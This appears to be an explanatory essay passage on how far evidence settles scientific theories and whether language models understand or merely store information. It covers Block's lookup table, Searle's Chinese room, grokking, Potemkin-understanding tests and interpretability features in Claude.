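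### When several theories fit the evidence

Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the evidence doesn't settle the choice between it and its rivals. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's law predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune where he had calculated it should be.

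Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's law of gravity predicted, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. This time the law was wrong, and general relativity accounted for the discrepancy. Uranus's orbit had posed a similar problem. For each orbit, a superintelligence in 1860 could have listed both explanations, an unseen planet or a wrong law, and it might have thought of general relativity, but it would have needed telescope observations to be sure which was right.

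More observations resolved both cases, but they may not help if two theories agree about every observation. Newton's mechanics, for instance, works equally well whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. In quantum mechanics, the theory of very small things, the physicist David Bohm proposed that particles always have exact positions and that a wave guides their motion. In the account given in most textbooks, particles don't always have exact positions, but both accounts predict the same results for ordinary experiments.

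A machine could favor the simpler theory, as Solomonoff's method does. But physicists disagree about which of these two is simpler, and no experiment of this kind would reveal a wrong choice. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that such ties are often temporary, because new instruments and background knowledge can make a difference observable. They are probably right about many cases, but the drifting universe looks like an exception, unless the two versions are just different descriptions of the same facts.

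### Quantum gravity and the missing measurements

Physicists lack an accepted theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity. String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, while loop quantum gravity describes space as made of discrete pieces. Any successful theory has to match general relativity at the scales already tested, so competing theories are expected to differ most clearly at extremely small distances. Exploring those distances directly would take particle collisions at about the Planck energy, 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts.

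The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator yet built, reaches 13,600 billion electronvolts, about a million billion times less than the Planck energy. With magnets of the same strength, the energy a ring can reach grows in proportion to its size, so the collider's 27 km ring would have to be about 2,500 light years around to reach the Planck energy. This estimate ignores the energy that the particles would radiate away.

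Well-chosen measurements can get around part of this problem. Some models predict that very energetic light travels slightly slower than other light, causing a delay that would add up over a long journey. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had travelled for about seven billion years. A very energetic photon arrived within about a second of the rest, which counted strongly against the simplest of these models. A superintelligence might think of many more tests like this, and it might also show, without any data, that some theories are inconsistent.

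In 2017 two groups of physicists proposed an experiment on a much smaller scale. They would hold two tiny objects close together, each in a quantum state with no single definite position, and check whether gravity alone links their states. The objects would have to be far heavier than anything physicists have yet put into such a state with the necessary separation. If gravity did link them, that would be strong evidence that gravity follows quantum rules, but the result would be compatible with both string theory and loop quantum gravity.

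## Stored information and understanding

If physicists ever agree on a theory of quantum gravity, a language model could soon learn to recite its equations from web pages without necessarily understanding them. Understanding affects how much a machine can know, because someone who understands a law can work out facts that nobody has written down.

### What understanding adds to knowledge

A person can know a fact in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining but not why, or what rain consists of. Understanding concerns the links between facts. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. Stephen Grimm describes it as grasping how things depend on one another well enough to anticipate how changing one would affect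 the rest. Henk de Regt emphasises the ability to apply what one has grasped to new cases. He distinguishes this ability from the feeling of understanding, which is unreliable. Many people think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, but give a badly mistaken explanation.

Suppose two pupils have learned the law of the pendulum,

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

where *T* is the time of one full swing, *L* is the pendulum's length and *g* is the strength of gravity. The first pupil can recite the law and say what each letter stands for. The second can also use it. If a clock with a steel pendulum loses five seconds a day in a heatwave, she can explain that the warm rod has grown slightly longer, and that raising the weight will correct the clock. She can work out that the clock would run at about two-fifths of its normal speed on the Moon. She also knows that a heavier weight would make no difference,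 because weight doesn't appear in the law. If her teacher has shown her where the law comes from, she knows that it holds only for small swings. A pendulum that swings 90 degrees to each side takes about 18 per cent longer than the law predicts.

Philosophers disagree about how far this ability separates understanding from knowledge. Alison Hills thinks understanding requires a kind of control over ideas that believing an explanation doesn't provide. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan reply that ordinary knowledge also involves abilities. Grimm argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006) that understanding is a kind of knowledge, while Kvanvig thinks understanding is compatible with a degree of luck that would rule out knowledge.

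Philosophers disagree about whether a person can pass on understanding by telling someone something. Myles Burnyeat thought that telling doesn't normally pass on understanding, while others think it can if the listener already has the right concepts. The question is relevant to language models because they learn mostly from what people have written.

The first pupil could hide his lack of understanding by also memorising the answers to questions about heatwaves and the Moon. The teacher would then need new questions to detect it, and the pupil would have to memorise those answers too.

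### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took this strategy to its limit. He imagined programmers writing out every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense, and storing the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After each further remark, it searches for conversations that match everything typed so far.

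This machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant, but it is no evidence of skill. Block concludes that whether an answer is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

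The obvious objection is that the list would be too long to exist. Block estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long such a machine could sustain a conversation. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information. That gives about 16.7 bits a second, or about 2^(16.7*t*) possible conversations after *t* seconds.

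| Length | Possible conversations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 10⁵⁰ | Atoms in the Earth |
| 24 seconds | about 10¹²⁰ | Lloyd's largest estimate of the bits the observable universe can hold |
| 1 minute | about 10³⁰¹ | None |

Even at one bit per conversation, a table of conversations longer than 24 seconds would not fit in the universe. Shieber assumed even denser storage, which raised the limit to 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older, and so ten times wider, added only 0.6 seconds. The machine would also have to fetch its answers before the conversation ended, and because no signal travels faster than light, this cut the limit to 27 seconds. For a sphere a mile in radius that held a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit would be less than six seconds.

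The table could be smaller if it stored only one reply to each remark, because it would then have to cover only the other person's words. If each party does half the talking, this roughly doubles these times, but they are still far short of an hour.

Block replied that the machine needs only to be logically possible. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That seems right, but conversation is still good evidence of something more than memory, because any real machine that converses sensibly for an hour must be using a method far more compact than a complete list.

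Block suggested that a smaller list combined with some tricks might still be enough. He was thinking of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects that the argument requires an exhaustive table, not a vague set of tricks. The objection is fair because nobody can judge whether unspecified tricks amount to intelligence.

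The size argument doesn't apply to short, fixed tests, because a list of answers to 10,000 exam questions fits easily on a phone. A model trained on the questions can do well without understanding the subject, so examiners need to ask questions that can't have been in its training data.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese Room argument (1980) is meant to apply to every program, however compact. Searle imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he sends back correct answers by following the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the symbols. The people outside think somebody in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also handles symbols only by their shapes, so Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

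The strongest reply is that Searle is only one component of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stored symbols, and the whole system can understand Chinese even if he doesn't. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. The philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. They would wrongly doubt that together they produce someone who understands English.

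Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, he argued, and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that his head would contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the first could not read the second's thoughts. How plausible this seems depends largely on what one already thinks about minds.

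Our intuitions about the room may also be unreliable because the man works so much more slowly than a real computer. A language model that uses each of a trillion parameters for one multiplication and one addition does two trillion operations to produce each word. A man who did one operation a second would need about 63,000 years per word. Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point in 1990 with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. Light is an electromagnetic wave, and a moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the man sees no light because he waves the magnet far too slowly. He would be wrong to conclude that light isn't an electromagnetic wave. Searle could answer that working faster would produce the symbols sooner but wouldn't make them mean anything to the machine.

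According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, by 2010 Searle was describing his conclusion as a claim about consciousness and whether a program's states are really about anything. The original argument doesn't directly support that version, and someone could hold that a program understands without being conscious.

Searle assumes that the room's answers are right, so his argument does not limit which questions a machine could answer or which laws it could discover. If he is correct, a superintelligence might explain the pendulum better than any physicist and still lack what he means by understanding.

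### The compression argument

Many researchers think that a machine without room to store every answer will tend to learn rules instead. For example, there are about 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers, and each answer takes about 34 bits to store. A model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bits each, could memorise about 60 billion answers, which is less than one in a billion. A model that reliably gets new sums right must therefore be calculating them in some way. The method for addition takes up almost no space compared with the full list.

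Morris and colleagues saw a similar change when they measured how much language models memorise from ordinary text. As they increased the amount of training text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. After that, the models memorised less of any particular passage and began to generalise.

The argument works only where there is a rule to find, so it doesn't apply to strangers' birthdays. A model may also learn a shortcut instead of the true rule, as the network that Vafa's team trained on planetary orbits did.

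### Grokking

Researchers can closely observe some small networks as they pass from memorising to generalising. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on tables of simple operations, leaving out part of each table as a test. One network saw half the table for division on a clock with 97 hours. Within 1,000 steps it answered the training examples almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the rest. Nearly a million steps later, it was almost perfect on those too. Networks that saw a smaller share of the table needed more training to generalise. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that a researcher discovered the effect after going on holiday without stopping a training run.

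In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It learned to represent each number as positions on several circles, using sines and cosines, and it added two numbers by combining their angles, much as turning a dial twice adds the two turns. When the researchers removed the sine and cosine components, the network's answers got worse, which showed that it was using them.

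The sudden jump in the test score was somewhat misleading. Nanda's team found that the network had been developing the circular method gradually while memorised answers still dominated. The score jumped when training removed those answers. Beckmann and Queloz cite later measurements in which a network's complexity falls as it starts to generalise, as one would expect if a short rule were replacing a long list of answers.

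Nanda's network, however, had enough space to memorise all 12,769 sums. The full table takes about 87,000 bits, and the network had more than 200,000 parameters, so at 2 bits each it could have stored the table about five times over. It learned the rule because training constantly shrank its parameters, and the circular method could produce the right answers with smaller ones. The compression argument therefore needs some pressure towards simplicity, but that pressure doesn't have to come from a lack of space.

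It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was usually weaker and required a slightly unusual set-up. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delayed improvement in linear regression, a standard method for fitting a weighted sum to data. Nobody would say that linear regression understands its data, so the delay itself isn't evidence of understanding. The procedure that Nanda's team found inside the network is better evidence.

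Even that procedure gives the network only part of what the second pupil has. She could switch to a clock with 12 hours as soon as someone explained the change, but Nanda's network has no input for the number of hours, so it would have to train again.

### Defining a concept and using it

For much larger models, researchers can test whether a model that can state an idea can also use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) assumes that human misunderstandings follow patterns. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. The paper defines a keystone as a smallest set of questions that only a person who has understood the concept could answer correctly. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still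 misapplies the concept, the researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

The researchers used definitions as their keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Each model then did three tasks for each concept it had defined correctly.

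| Task | Published failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because the researchers doubled the error rate, so that a model guessing yes or no, which is right half the time, would score 1. The models classified nearly three-quarters of the examples correctly, which is well above chance but poor for someone who can give a correct definition. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, filled in a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the line didn't rhyme.

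To measure how common such contradictions were, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. In another test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had got right, answered them and marked the answers. Here o3-mini's marks were still wrong or inconsistent in about a third of cases.

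### How much the Potemkin test shows

The weakest part of the test is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. The first pupil can define every letter in the pendulum law but can't use the law, and most teachers have met someone like him, so a correct definition is a poor keystone for humans too. Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this, giving the example of a student who can state the quadratic formula but has never applied it. They repeated the analysis using only concepts for which a model had given a correct definition and correctly classified several examples. The models did only a little better on further examples than in the original analysis, so a more demanding keystone doesn't remove the problem.

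The researchers also didn't measure how often people who know the definitions fail the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make, and the GPT-4o poem is a convincing one. Other tasks are harder to judge. For the psychological concepts, they asked models whether posts from an online advice forum showed biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, then compared the answers with experts' labels. Careful people might disagree with some of those labels.

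Some failures may also have a narrower cause. A language model processes pieces of written words and gets little direct information about how they sound, which makes rhymes and syllables difficult. A deaf person might have similar trouble despite understanding what a rhyme is. But missing information about sound can't explain the failures in game theory, where a model needs only the numbers in the question.

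The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates may not hold for newer ones. Some evidence suggests newer models are better at applying what they can state, at least in physics, where the best score on the original CritPt problems nearly quadrupled in about a year. But CritPt doesn't test definitions, so it doesn't measure how often models fail to use a law they can state.

### Looking for concepts inside a model

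Researchers can find another kind of evidence in a model's internal activity. In 2024 Anthropic researchers led by Adly Templeton searched the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular things or properties. One feature became active when text in many languages named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model received a picture of it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks.

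The feature affects what the model writes, rather than only accompanying mentions of the bridge. When the researchers forced the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model began steering every conversation towards the bridge. It even replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge when someone asked about the model's physical form. The experiment doesn't show how much the model can work out about the bridge, such as what would happen if one of its cables snapped.

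Beckmann and Queloz use evidence of this kind to propose three grades of understanding.

- **Conceptual understanding** means connecting different descriptions and appearances of the same thing, as the bridge feature does. For the pendulum, it would mean recognising a clock's weight, a child's swing and a diagram as the same kind of object.
- **Understanding of the state of the world** means connecting such concepts into particular facts and keeping track of changes, for example that this pendulum is one metre long and that someone has just shortened it.
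- **Principled understanding** means having a compact internal procedure that links many facts, so that the model no longer has to memorise each one. The pendulum law does this for periods and lengths, and the circular method does it for sums on a clock.

This scale is more useful than a yes-or-no question about whether models understand, because a model can reach different grades on different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the more sophisticated mechanisms don't replace the simpler ones. A model may use a general procedure for one question and a memorised phrase or a rough rule of thumb for the next. This could explain the Potemkin results, if a model recites a definition it has read hundreds of times but writes the poem with a different, weaker mechanism.

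The grades are based on the view that understanding consists of making connections, so features and procedures can count as evidence of it. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept all of these findings and still regard them as facts about symbols rather than evidence of understanding.

### What an experiment could settle

No experiment could settle the dispute with Searle, because he already grants that the machine gives every right answer, and his argument applies to any program. Hills and Khalifa disagree about which abilities understanding requires, but this too is mainly a disagreement about how to use the word, since both would expect the second pupil to correct the clock.

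Researchers could test whether models fail in ways that people don't. They could give the Potemkin tasks to several hundred people, keep those who define a concept correctly and count how many of them misapply it. If a quarter of those people misclassified the examples, the models' results would look much less strange.

Researchers could also test whether a model uses the same concept to define something and to apply it. They would look for a feature that is active while the model explains an ABAB rhyme, suppress it, and have the model explain the rhyme again and write a poem that uses it. If both got worse, they would probably depend on the same internal concept. If only the explanation got worse, the model would be relying on something else to write the poem.

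The most direct test of Grimm's account would use an invented law. A researcher could simulate pendulums whose swing time depends on their weight, train a network only on short pendulums under one strength of gravity, and then give it a few measurements from a world with stronger gravity. A network that had only memorised the training cases would have no stored answers for the new ones. If it correctly predicted the swing times of long pendulums in that world, it would be doing what the second pupil does when she works out how the clock would run on the Moon.
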